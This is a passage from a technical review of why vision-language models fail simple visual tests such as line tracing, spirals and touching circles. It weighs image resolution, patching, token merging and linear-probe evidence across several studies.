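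The results are easier to reconcile than the two accounts of them. The strongest models in the circuit test also did worse with each additional crossing, which fits the second account. Berman and Deng concluded that they could not tell whether these models traced lines inaccurately or used better shortcuts. The models are also a year apart, so some of the apparent difference may be due to progress. The successor to a model that could not follow a line at all in 2025 may lose the line only at crossings.

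The markers make a comparison even harder because they divide TraversalBench's path into straight hops, so the model only has to find the next marker along a segment and repeat. The wires in Circuit Connections have no markers. A model could therefore do well on TraversalBench and still fail to follow a long, unmarked wire. One could test this by removing the markers from TraversalBench's drawings, making sure each image contains several lines, and asking only which end point a given line reaches.

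The tunnel-vision account also covers tasks without crossings, such as comparing two objects, but some evidence from those tasks fits it poorly. In another version of Object Re-Identification, the parts of the object did not have to be connected. This should not have made the task easier if models struggled to combine evidence from separate places. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 to 17 points higher on this version and on one where the object stayed in place. In the scavenger hunt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors came from confusing a shape with a similar one nearby, which is a local mistake within a longer search, much like taking the wrong branch at a crossing.

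### Losing a line that crosses nothing

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, redrew Circuit Connections with wires of a single colour that never cross or overlap, and placed coloured dots along each wire. The model had to list the dots in order and name the component at the end. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the 354 wires right, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%.

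Across the six models tested, 40 to 54% of the errors were jumps to an adjacent wire, in which the model started on the correct wire but switched to a neighbour and followed that instead. Many other answers had the wrong first dot, including about 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, so it often failed to start on the right wire.

Longer paths could still have contributed to those results. Hong and colleagues ruled this out in a second test, Swirl, where the model lists eight coloured dots along a single spiral. They kept the length of the line constant and wound it more tightly, from about one and a half turns to about two and a half, which brought neighbouring turns closer together. Ten people also did the test. The models answered without extended reasoning:

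| | Loose spiral | Medium | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On tight spirals, most models usually erred by jumping outward to the dot on the next turn. Gemini 3 Flash made 52 errors per 100 images, but only about 3 were jumps of this kind, so the closeness of the turns must have affected it in some other way.

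A simpler experiment shows that neighbouring dots interfere only when lines connect them into paths that the model could follow by mistake. Qwen3-VL-8B listed four dots along a straight line correctly every time when the line was alone, and 98% of the time with one parallel line beside it. With a parallel line on each side, accuracy fell to 28%. Removing the two extra lines but leaving their dots brought it back up to 99%. Part of the drop came from choosing the wrong line at the start, since the model named the wrong first dot in about a third of the images with three lines.

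Confusion between neighbouring lines could explain part of what both earlier studies found. At a crossing, another line touches the correct one. In a circuit diagram, a wire to a distant component probably passes more neighbouring wires than a short one does, so accuracy could fall with distance even if distance itself posed no particular difficulty for the model.

Hong and colleagues also tried a task close to BlindTest's original one, using 20 crops of real transit maps and synthetic maps in the same style. They gave each model a line's colour and a starting station and asked it to list the remaining stations in order, this time with reasoning switched on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 30 of the 50 questions correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 29, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 16. On one synthetic map, all six models failed to follow the purple line, and several added a nearby station that is not on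 it.

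## How much image resolution, patches and token merging explain

Tight spirals, crowded letters and nearly touching circles all have fine detail in a small part of the picture. A natural explanation for the errors is that the models work from a blurred copy. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had this idea when they designed BlindTest, and expected a model with "blurry" vision to name the wrong letter under the red oval and to lose track of circles where their outlines cross. If blur is the cause, accuracy should rise when more pixels reach the encoder, and details much larger than a patch should not cause errors.

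### The gap between two circles, in patches

How wide a gap is for the encoder depends on the size of the picture after resizing. Let C be the canvas width, R the side length after resizing and p the width of a patch. The gap is d times the circles' diameter, so

gap in patches = d × (diameter / C) × (R / p)

The narrowest gap in BlindTest is 0.05 of a circle's diameter (d = 0.05), between circles a seventh as wide as the canvas. In an encoder with 336-pixel images and 14-pixel patches, that gap is 0.05 × 1/7 × 336 = 2.4 pixels, or 0.17 of a patch. The circles scale with the canvas across all three canvas sizes, so a larger canvas doesn't widen the gap if a system resizes every image to the same resolution. If a system keeps the 1,155-pixel canvas at full size, the gap is 8.25 pixels.

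| Side length after resizing | Narrowest gap | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 2.4 pixels (0.17 patch) | 42 pixels (3.0 patches) |
| 384 pixels | 2.7 pixels (0.20 patch) | 48 pixels (3.4 patches) |
| 896 pixels | 6.4 pixels (0.46 patch) | 112 pixels (8.0 patches) |
| 1,155 pixels | 8.25 pixels (0.59 patch) | 144 pixels (10.3 patches) |

At 336 pixels, 192 of the 480 drawings with separate circles have a gap narrower than one patch. The models made most of their errors at small gaps, as we would expect if blur were the cause. But GPT-4o's mistakes at d = 0.5 do not fit this explanation, because that gap is at least 24 pixels, or 1.7 patches, even at this size. The models' errors on lines that never cross do not fit it either, because those lines stay at least two patches apart vertically at the same size.

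### What tiling adds and what it cuts

Tiling lets a system keep more detail from a large canvas. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues list how many vectors two open models produced for each canvas size. LLaVA-OneVision produced 3, 10 and 17 sets of 729 vectors as the canvas grew, which is consistent with one reduced copy of the whole image plus 2, 9 and 16 tiles. Phi-3.5, by contrast, produced 5 sets of 576 vectors at every canvas size, which is consistent with a reduced copy plus four tiles.

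The extra detail has a drawback for this task, because a two-by-two or four-by-four grid of tiles has a border at the centre of the canvas, where BlindTest's program always places the gap. The two facing edges then fall in different tiles, which the encoder processes separately. The encoder can compare the edges directly only in the reduced copy, where the narrowest gap is again about a fifth of a patch. The language model could still infer the gap from the white strips at the edges of neighbouring tiles. Scores for each canvas size would show whether the extra tiles helped LLaVA-OneVision, but the paper gives only the model's overall score.

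### Details smaller than a patch

The first layer of CLIP's ViT-L encoder linearly converts the 588 color values of a 14×14-pixel patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Because the vector has more numbers than the patch has values, the conversion can be one-to-one. The vector can therefore in principle preserve every pixel value in the patch, including those that show a gap 2.4 pixels wide.

Smaller encoders may not have that much room. The smallest one in *OpenVision* (2025), a family of openly published encoders, represents each patch as a vector of 192 numbers. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, so the first layer has to discard some of them. The encoder also comes in a version with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which have exactly 192 values. Even when the vector is large enough to hold every value, training determines how much of the detail the later layers preserve.

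The position of the patch borders also matters. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests this with grids of coloured cells on a 512-pixel image and an encoder with 16-pixel patches. In a 32 by 32 grid, each cell fills one patch. In a 48 by 48 grid, patch borders cut through five of every nine cells. A 64 by 64 grid is denser, but each patch holds exactly four whole cells. Probes trained on the frozen encoder's output tended to recover whole cells more accurately than cells split by a border. Density alone therefore did not determine accuracy.

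Models can count less accurately when shapes line up with the patches. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models for the size of a six-by-six grid of randomly coloured cells with no lines between them. They varied the cell width, tested 200 images at each width, and repeated the experiment six times. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever the cell width, after resizing, was a multiple of the patch width. At those widths, each patch has a single colour and contains no edge. With 14-pixel patches, for example, cells 28 pixels wide would be harder to count than slightly smaller ones.

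Hu and colleagues conclude that dividing the image into patches hides the edges, much as dividing text into tokens hides the letters of a word. Blur cannot explain the pattern, because widening the cells slightly makes the models' counts less accurate. The colours of neighbouring patches still show where the edges are, so the models apparently rely on edges inside patches and make poor use of differences between patches. BlindTest's grids have black lines, so this problem should affect them less.

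The position of the patch borders might affect results on the two-circle test. At R = 336, the image is 24 patches wide, and the border between the twelfth and thirteenth patches runs through the centre of the gap. At R = 384, the centre of the gap lies inside a patch. Shifting both circles sideways by half a patch would show whether this matters, but the gap is always centred in BlindTest.

R and p are usually unknown for commercial models, but Hu and colleagues estimated them from the drops in accuracy. If a system resizes every image to the same R, a grid that fills the image is always the same size after resizing, and the regular drops disappear. They therefore put the grid in the corner of a larger blank canvas. If a system shrinks a 672-pixel canvas to 336 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches, accuracy should drop at every multiple of 28 pixels. The method worked on open Qwen models and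 on GPT and Claude models, so researchers could use it to work out the gap in patches for systems they cannot inspect.

### Merging by averaging and by joining

Many systems merge tokens after encoding an image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, does this. The encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, which gives 4,096 vectors, and average pooling reduces them to 256 visual tokens. Each token is the mean of 16 vectors and covers 56 by 56 pixels. The narrowest gap between the circles is almost half as wide as a patch, but only 11% as wide as a pooled token.

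Averaging gives the same result whatever the order of the vectors. A token might therefore indicate that one of its 16 patches contained a gap, but not which one, unless the vectors carry that information. A detail present in only one vector also contributes just a sixteenth of the mean. An area of 56 by 56 pixels has 9,408 colour values, while the vectors of LLaVA-OneVision's SigLIP encoder have 1,152 numbers, so the argument that a vector has room for every pixel no longer holds. Two plain discs take far fewer than 9,408 numbers to describe, so the gap could survive, but only if training had led the encoder to preserve it.

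Joining vectors can preserve more information than averaging them. In the version that *LaCo* (2025) describes, the system joins each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors end to end, turning four vectors of 1,152 numbers into one of 4,608. This step loses nothing, and each number's position shows which patch it came from. A small network then reduces the vector to 1,152 numbers. This can lose information, but the network can learn in training what to keep, whereas an average gives every patch the same weight.

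Phi-3.5 appears to join vectors in this way. Its five sets of 576 vectors become 757 tokens. Merging every four vectors into one would leave 720 tokens, and the other 37 could be separators between rows and between the two views of the image. Each merged token would cover 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 colour values, and each token has 3,072 numbers, so even merging need not discard any pixels.

Other methods merge similar tokens wherever they are in the image. According to *PPE* (2025), such methods typically discard the tokens' original positions, which can disrupt the spatial layout. That would be especially harmful for drawings in which only the arrangement of the shapes matters.

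*Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) measures how much stronger merging lowers scores on general benchmarks. With a standard merging network, the average score was 54.93 for two-by-two blocks and about 52.3 for three-by-three blocks. A better method raised the three-by-three score to 54.85, with fewer than half as many tokens as two-by-two merging, so much of the loss came from how the standard network combined the vectors rather than from the number of tokens. The improvement was largest on benchmarks with a lot of text, where small details matter most.

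The paper also points out that when most patches in a block show only background, they dominate the merged token and obscure the details. BlindTest's drawings are mostly blank canvas, so they could be particularly vulnerable, but the benchmarks in this comparison were not drawings of simple shapes. A direct test would keep the encoder and the language model the same, train versions with different amounts of merging, and measure the narrowest gap each version could detect.

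### Larger canvases

These are the commercial models' scores on the two circles for each canvas size, calculated from the figures in BlindTest's appendix and averaged over both questions:

| | 384 pixels | 769 pixels | 1,155 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.3% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.7% | 93.9% | 93.2% |

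GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet improved when the canvas doubled in width, but not when it grew further. That would make sense if both systems shrank the largest canvas to about the size of the middle one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the smallest canvas, which blur cannot explain. But when counting overlapping shapes, it was the only model that improved steadily as the canvas grew.

A larger canvas does not guarantee a sharper picture for the encoder, so Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the ability to see whether two circles meet does not depend on image quality. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tests models at input sizes from 224 to 4,096 pixels. It avoids this problem by recording the number of visual tokens that reach the language model, which differs between models at the same input size.

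The spacing experiments also don't rule out blur as the cause of the failures. If a system resizes every image to a fixed resolution R, moving the shapes apart adds pixels to the gap between them, but enlarging the canvas doesn't. Blur could therefore explain both why extra space helped and why larger canvases made little difference.

Changes that remain after resizing are a better test. BlindTest's thicker lines, which did not improve the line scores, are twice as wide as the thin ones at any R. For the nested squares, doubling the line width from 3 to 6 pixels raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 95% and lowered GPT-4o's from 58.75% to 52.5%, differences of only four and five answers out of 80. The circles could provide another test, because at the same d the gap between the largest circles is 1.75 times as wide as the gap between the smallest, but the paper does not report accuracy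 by diameter.

Newer models have not gained much from larger images either. Hong and colleagues doubled the width and height of their tightest spirals, from 640 to 1,280 pixels. Accuracy went from 20.3% to 22.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 48.3% to 47.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K3 improved from 8.7% to 16.0%, so resolution may have accounted for a small part of its errors. The systems could have shrunk these images too. But even at the original size, each dot and the line around it covered about three by three patches, by the researchers' estimate, and no patch contained two dots. Berman and Deng likewise inferred that the strongest models in their wiring test had gained visual resolution but still could not trace reliably.

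### Images that are easier to read when small

Extra pixels can also make a task harder. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) generated 112 pictures of ordinary scenes with a word or an object hidden in the large-scale pattern of light and dark. People can find the hidden content by stepping back or squinting. Eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found at most 5.36% of the hidden words or objects when asked directly. After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models identified 91 to 100%.

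Five of the models were also tested on one picture at a range of sizes. All five could read the hidden words at 32 to 128 pixels, and none could at larger sizes. Changing the brightness and contrast almost never helped. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in large images causes the failure, because many nearly identical vectors describing local texture mask the overall pattern. Shrinking the picture averages the texture away.

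Shrinking the images in the same way would ruin the circle test, because the narrowest gap would be less than one pixel wide at 128 pixels and less than a quarter of a pixel at 32. The hidden pictures show that high resolution does not ensure good perception, but not whether a model has enough resolution to detect a small gap.

### Encoders with different input sizes

Training the same kind of encoder at several input sizes gives cleaner evidence than enlarging a canvas. *OpenVision* trains encoders at 84, 224 and 336 pixels. Scores on questions about text in photographs rose from 50.4 to 57.7 and then 61.2, and on charts from 12.1 to 13.9 and then 15.7. Scores on science questions did not improve. Resolution matters for small print, though on the text questions the second increase helped less than the first. If BlindTest's images were shrunk to 84 pixels, their narrowest gap would be only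 0.6 pixels wide, and an encoder could well miss it.

*Euclid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared eight encoders on geometric images by training small models to find which labelled points lie on a line and to decide which of two lines is longer. Every encoder supplied 256 visual tokens. The two that learned fastest were ConvNeXt networks, which apply small filters across the image in overlapping steps. The other six were vision transformers, which split the image into separate patches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this splitting makes it harder to preserve fine geometric detail. But the ConvNeXt encoders also had about five times as many pixels to work with, because they took 512-pixel images and the others took 224-pixel images. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of patches from the effect of resolution.

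Their benchmark, Geoperception, provides stronger evidence against blur as the cause. It uses diagrams from high-school textbooks and leaves out borderline cases. For instance, when a model has to say whether an angle is acute or obtuse, the angle differs from a right angle by at least 10 degrees. None of the ten models tested did better on this task than GPT-4o-mini did without seeing the image. Blur could have made the points' small letter labels hard to read, but it is unlikely to have made such angles look alike.

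Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with a 512-pixel ConvNeXt encoder and a language model of only 1.5 billion parameters on synthetic diagrams. The trained model scored 82.98% on finding the points on a line in the textbook diagrams, where none of the ten other models had reached 30%. Its encoder still supplied only 256 visual tokens, which were enough for a task at which much larger models had failed.

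## What linear probes recover from vision encoders

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues changed their minds about why the models fail. In the first version of their paper, they said a VLM sees at best like a person with myopia and at worst guesses like an intelligent blind person. They then blamed the conversion of images into tokens, and finally the language models' failure to put into words what the encoders capture.

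The latest explanation relies on linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal vector by a weight, adds up the products and picks an answer according to the total. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged. If such a simple rule gives the right answer for images it was not trained on, the vector must contain the answer or something that reliably correlates with it.

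### Lines and circles in two small models

The team probed the half-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, which has a SigLIP encoder, and the 4.2-billion-parameter Phi-3.5, which has a CLIP encoder. They chose small models because they reasoned that if these encoders hold enough information, those of larger models probably do too.

For the circles, they generated 11,100 new images, spread evenly over the distances between the circles. They trained each probe on 8,880 images, used 1,110 to select the best version, and tested it on the remaining 1,110. For the lines, they generated 6,300 images and used 4,410 for training, 945 for selection and 945 for testing.

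The probe did not receive the patch vectors one by one. The researchers averaged all the vectors for an image into one and used that as the input to logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. LLaVA-OneVision encodes larger images in more pieces, so the average covers 2,187 vectors on the smallest canvas and 12,393 on the largest. The team trained one set of probes on the encoder's output and another on the projector's. The paper gives the results in two rows, one for each model:

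| | Upper row | Lower row |
|---|---|---|
| Lines: probe before the projector | 99.47% | 100% |
| Lines: probe after the projector | 99.58% | 100% |
| Lines: full model | 33.14% | 37.78% |
| Circles: probe before the projector | 99.82% | 100% |
| Circles: probe after the projector | 99.73% | 100% |
| Circles: full model | 73.21% | 83.63% |

The paper is inconsistent about which model each row describes. The full-model scores in the upper row match the paper's other scores for LLaVA-OneVision, so that row should describe the SigLIP encoder. But the text attributes the 99.47% to CLIP and the perfect scores to SigLIP. The caption also pairs CLIP with LLaVA-OneVision and SigLIP with Phi-3.5, the reverse of the paper's description. The mix-up hardly affects the argument, because the upper row's scores correspond to only four or five errors on 945 line images and two or three on 1,110 circle images.

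The full models did far worse than the probes, which made almost no errors. LLaVA-OneVision was at chance on the lines and scored only about 8 points higher on the circles than always answering "No" would. The models' scores come from BlindTest's own images rather than the probes' test images, but both sets contain the same kind of drawing. The probes' accuracy was nearly the same before and after the projector, so the projector did not destroy the information either.

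### Circles and coloured area

The researchers also tested probes on circles at different distances from those used in training. Here d is again the gap as a fraction of the circles' diameter, with negative values for overlaps. Probes trained only on small gaps and overlaps (d = 0.05 and -0.05) made no errors on larger ones (d = 0.25 and -0.25), whichever encoder they used. When the training and test distances were swapped, accuracy fell by at least 18%.

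Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues take the successful transfer as evidence that the probes had not merely fitted their training images. That is reasonable, but the transfer does not show that the probes measured the gap, because a probe that relied on total coloured area would also transfer in only one direction.

Two separate circles of a given size always cover the same total area. Overlapping them reduces that area by 7.2% at d = -0.25 but by only 0.7% at d = -0.05. A probe trained to separate the d = -0.05 overlaps from separate circles would have a cut-off at a reduction of about 0.35%, so it would also classify every deeper overlap correctly. A probe trained with the d = -0.25 overlaps instead would have a cut-off at about 3.6% and would misclassify the shallow overlaps as separate circles.

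If the circles varied in size as they do in BlindTest, where the largest cover about three times the area of the smallest, the probe would need some cue to their size as well as the total coloured area to detect overlap. The encoder would also have to preserve area very precisely, because the shallow overlap between two circles 96 pixels in diameter removes only 96 of about 14,500 coloured pixels. The area explanation is therefore possible but not likely. Varying the two diameters independently would make the shortcut much less useful.

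### Why the line result is stronger

The result on the line task is harder to dismiss, because a linear rule cannot compute the number of crossings from the positions of the lines. The count depends on whether the blue or the red line is higher at the left edge, the middle and the right edge. Suppose the vector contained only these three facts, coded as +1 where blue is higher and -1 where red is.

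The patterns (+1, +1, +1) and (-1, -1, -1) both mean no crossing. A linear rule gives each possible answer a score equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the three numbers. The weighted sums for these two patterns cancel, so each answer's average score over the pair is its constant. "None" must score higher than "two" on both patterns, so it must have the larger constant. The patterns (+1, -1, +1) and (-1, +1, -1) both mean two crossings, and by the same argument "two" must have the larger constant, so no linear rule can classify all four patterns correctly.

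The probes were right on at least 99.47% of the line images, so the encoders must have combined the positions into a more direct representation of the crossings. They may have a feature that responds wherever red meets blue. Averaging that feature would measure how much of the image contains such places, and a linear probe could convert that measure into a count.

This would also fit the weaker transfer on the lines. In the comparison highlighted in the paper's appendix, accuracy fell by 24% when the researchers trained a probe on close lines and tested it on distant ones, and by 39% in the opposite direction. Close lines tend to overlap over a longer stretch where they cross, so a probe that added up the places where the colours meet would need a different scale for each distance. The probes apparently learned a rule that works well for the spacings in their training images but not for every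 spacing.

### Labels for the probe and none for the model

The comparison gives the probe a large advantage. It learned from thousands of labelled images of the same kind as the test images, and it had only two or three possible answers. The full model had to answer a question in words without any training on the task. Its failure could mean that it cannot access the information, or that it never learned to connect that information with words such as "overlapping".

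The paper includes one experiment in which a full model also received labels. Bunny, the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, started at 17.1% on the overlap question and 11.7% on the touching question. Training on 10,000 or 20,000 two-circle images raised its accuracy to at most 36.8%, still far below the probes. The training seems to have gone wrong, because after 50,000 images the model produced only the end-of-text token. Its initial scores were also lower than it would have earned by giving any single answer every time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a full model could learn. A fairer test would freeze the encoder and projector of LLaVA-OneVision or Phi-3.5 and train the language model on the same 8,880 circle images as the probe.

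Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also generalise further than their data allow. They conclude that the encoders extract enough information to solve BlindTest, but they probed only two of its seven tasks, and they call those two arguably the simplest. It is sound to extend their result to larger models in the LLaVA-OneVision family, because the versions with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters have identical encoders. Applying it to GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude is a guess, since outside researchers cannot read those models' internal vectors.

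### Detecting a blur

A probe's results also depend on what it learned to detect. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much this changed the next-word probabilities of six open models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Idefics families. On three sets of perception questions, the blur left these probabilities almost unchanged for 40 to 97% of the samples.

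Zhang then took 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive in this way and trained probes on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were right 72 to 79% of the time, while the models' most likely next word changed in 2 to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and calls the difference, 66 to 71 points, a gap between the encoder and the language model.

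The subtraction overstates the gap because the two figures have different baselines. Random guessing would make the probe right half the time, whereas a model that didn't use the image would never change its answer. Keeping the same answer can also be reasonable, for instance if the object is still recognisable after blurring. And a program used the main noun in the question to locate the relevant region, so it may sometimes have blurred the wrong place.

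More importantly, the probe only had to detect the blur. An encoder can register that part of a picture is blurred without encoding the information needed to answer the question. The probes also did better, at 86 to 91%, on samples where the blur affected the model's output, so the encoder's signal was already weaker for the insensitive samples. A probe trained to predict the correct answers, like those Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used for lines and circles, would be more informative.

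### What averaging hides

Averaging the patch vectors makes a probe small and quick to train, but it suits counting better than locating objects. If each crossing adds a similar amount to some feature, the average preserves the total but, as with pooled visual tokens, not how much each patch contributed. If the patch vectors recorded only what each patch contained, a picture with a dog on the left and a cat on the right would have the same average as one with the animals swapped. Encoders do add information about position, but averaging can still blur which object is where.

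The probes in Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, show this pattern. The researchers averaged the vectors from each encoder and trained probes to count one to four objects in synthetic scenes, or to tell whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Guessing would give 25% on both tasks. These are the results for four models that can answer questions in words:

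| | Counting: probe on the encoder | Counting: model's answer | Layout: probe on the encoder | Layout: model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 96.6% | 82.0% | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0% | 81.0% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 93.1% | 73.8% | 50.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 94.4% | 81.2% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

The counting result resembles BlindTest's. The probes beat the models' answers by 12 to 19 points, and probes placed after the projector did about as well as those before it. The gap between probes and answers is much smaller than for the crossing lines, probably because the models can already count up to four separate objects fairly well.

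Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, a check that the BlindTest experiment lacks. Shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so a probe that did well on them would be powerful enough to learn the task by itself, and its success on the real labels would reveal little about the encoder. But this control cannot rule out shortcuts such as coloured area, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the shortcut.

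The researchers conclude that the encoders lose information about how objects are arranged. They suggest that the encoders saw too few examples, since only about 0.2% of the captions in one large training set describe spatial relations. About 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data concerns such relations, and they think this training made up for some of the loss.

The paper's own figures count against this explanation. The larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74% of the layout questions correctly from the same encoder output on which the probe scored about 50%. Its base language model scored 25.6% without the images, so LLaVA-1.5 was not guessing from the wording of the questions. Fine-tuning can teach a model how to read an arrangement, but the positions of objects in a new picture have to come from the encoder. The encoder must therefore have passed on at least some of the information that the probe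 failed to find.

All seven encoders in the study scored between 47 and 50.5%. A probe would score about 50% if it could distinguish objects that were side by side from objects that were one above the other, but not which object was on which side. Averaging could well hide which object was on which side. The probe may also have lacked necessary information, because "left" and "right" depend on which object the question mentions first, and the probe receives only the image.

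Another experiment by Chandhok and colleagues may also reflect averaging. When they replaced the backgrounds of photographs with plain black or white, probes for recognising the main object improved by about 11 to 12 points, but the models' answers improved by only about 4 to 5. They attribute the difference to information that the language model loses. But a cluttered background also adds irrelevant vectors to the probe's average, whereas the language model receives the vectors separately and may be able to ignore the irrelevant ones. Removing the background would then help the probe more, even if the language model lost no information.

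A low score from a probe on averaged vectors is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks the information. Stronger evidence would require a probe that keeps the patches separate, enough training images, and a full model that also fails. The probes for dense colour grids described earlier come closer, because they had to recover the colours of individual cells and tended to do worse on cells cut by a patch border. A more flexible probe might still recover colours that these probes missed.

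### Points on a scatter plot

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of position in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They drew 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. Each point in a plot has its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red square, and a whole-number position on an 8 by 8 grid. They tested LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B.

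They trained 16 probes at every layer, one for each combination of shape and colour, to predict that point's two coordinates. Each probe was therefore trained to locate a specific object, unlike the layout probes in the previous study. The training images covered 48 of the 64 possible positions, and the test images used the other 16. A probe could not succeed by memorising positions, because each test position paired a horizontal and a vertical coordinate that had not appeared together in training.

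The probes reached 100% accuracy in the vision encoders of all three models. Yet when the models had to list the coordinates of every point, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy peaked at 60% and also fell to about 20%, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

This is better evidence than the two-circle experiment that an encoder can capture exact spatial information missing from the model's answer. But it comes from well-separated points, each at its own position on the grid, rather than from narrow gaps or overlapping outlines. An encoder that locates every point correctly could still fail to capture the gap between two circles.

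The study also offers a reason why averages can work so well for small details. Tartaglini and colleagues swapped the internal vectors of the patches containing the points between two similar plots and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly, much as Che and colleagues did with dots. This always worked at the start of the encoder but worked less often in deeper layers, while the patches without points remained as important as before or became more so. Replacing all the vectors in a layer worked better than replacing those of either group of patches alone.

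Information about a point therefore spreads to other parts of the image as the encoder processes it. If information about the gap between two circles spreads the same way, the gap could affect many of the 2,187 or more vectors in BlindTest's average, not just the few that cover it. A probe could then detect the gap from the average, even though averaging would almost erase a signal confined to a single patch.

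Tartaglini and colleagues also caution that information a linear probe fails to recover might still be in the vectors in a more complicated form. They add that a successful probe may be relying on features that the model ignores or uses for something else.

When the probes were extended into the language models, accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover. In LLaMA-3.2, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, the points' positions remained relatively easy to recover throughout. InternVL3 was also the only one of the three that could still list the points accurately in crowded plots.

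## Whether the language model fails to use what the encoder holds

Linear probes could locate the points of a scatter plot from the output of LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, but they were much less accurate once the vectors had entered the language model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), by Stephanie Fu and three co-authors, reports a similar loss on other tasks, such as finding the same part of an object in two photographs or matching paintings by style. Direct readouts of the VLMs' vision encoders did better than the VLMs' own answers, and the researchers attributed the gap to how the language model uses visual information.

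That doesn't explain why a language model would fail to use what it receives from the encoder. Proposed explanations include late fusion, the size of the language model, and the lack of words for many visual details.

### Encoding the image before the question

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues proposed late fusion as a cause of the errors on BlindTest but did not test it, and their probe results are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. A direct test would train two versions of the same model in the same way, but give the question to the encoder in only one of them.

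In most current VLMs, the question can't change the vectors of the image tokens, either in the encoder or in any layer of the language model. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models place the image before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Only the tokens of the question and the answer can therefore pick out the relevant part of the picture.

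This suggests a simpler experiment: putting the question before the image. The encoder would still process the image without the question, but the language model could use the question when processing the image tokens. Higher accuracy on the two-circle test would support the late-fusion account. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because models may handle an unfamiliar order badly.

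Veikherman and colleagues tried a different change in two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When a model had given a wrong answer about an object in a photograph, they increased the attention from every word of the prompt to the object's part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which a probe had found the right answer in the image tokens, and 12% of the other errors. The image tokens themselves did not change, so these corrections did not require giving the encoder the question. But the researchers had to supply the object's location, and the same change made almost 5% of the correct answers wrong.

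### A larger language model behind the same encoder

If the language model is the weak point, a larger one should do better with the same encoder. LLaVA-OneVision comes in three sizes, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe the encoders of the smallest and largest as identical. These are the BlindTest scores for one version of each size:

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
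|---|---|---|---|
| Line intersections | 17.28% | 48.17% | 45.83% |
| Two circles | 75.07% | 83.93% | 90.92% |
| Circled letter | 9.78% | 42.79% | 44.71% |
| Overlapping circles | 12.50% | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| Overlapping pentagons | 9.58% | 7.29% | 11.74% |
| Nested squares | 20.42% | 42.92% | 87.07% |
| Grid | 0.38% | 21.02% | 8.95% |
| Subway map | 5.56% | 47.22% | 58.06% |
| Mean | 18.82% | 39.17% | 45.92% |

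The largest model scored 27 points higher than the smallest, but three-quarters of that gain came between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the remaining gain came from nested squares. The 72-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one on lines and much worse on grids. In a second version of these models, the largest had a slightly lower mean score than the middle one.

The smallest model's scores probably reflect more than poor perception. It was right on only 5.56% of the subway maps. The answer there is always 1, 2 or 3, and always answering "1" would have scored at least 33%. The model must often have given impossible numbers or answers that the script could not parse. A larger language model would fix much of this problem even if it extracted no more information from the image.

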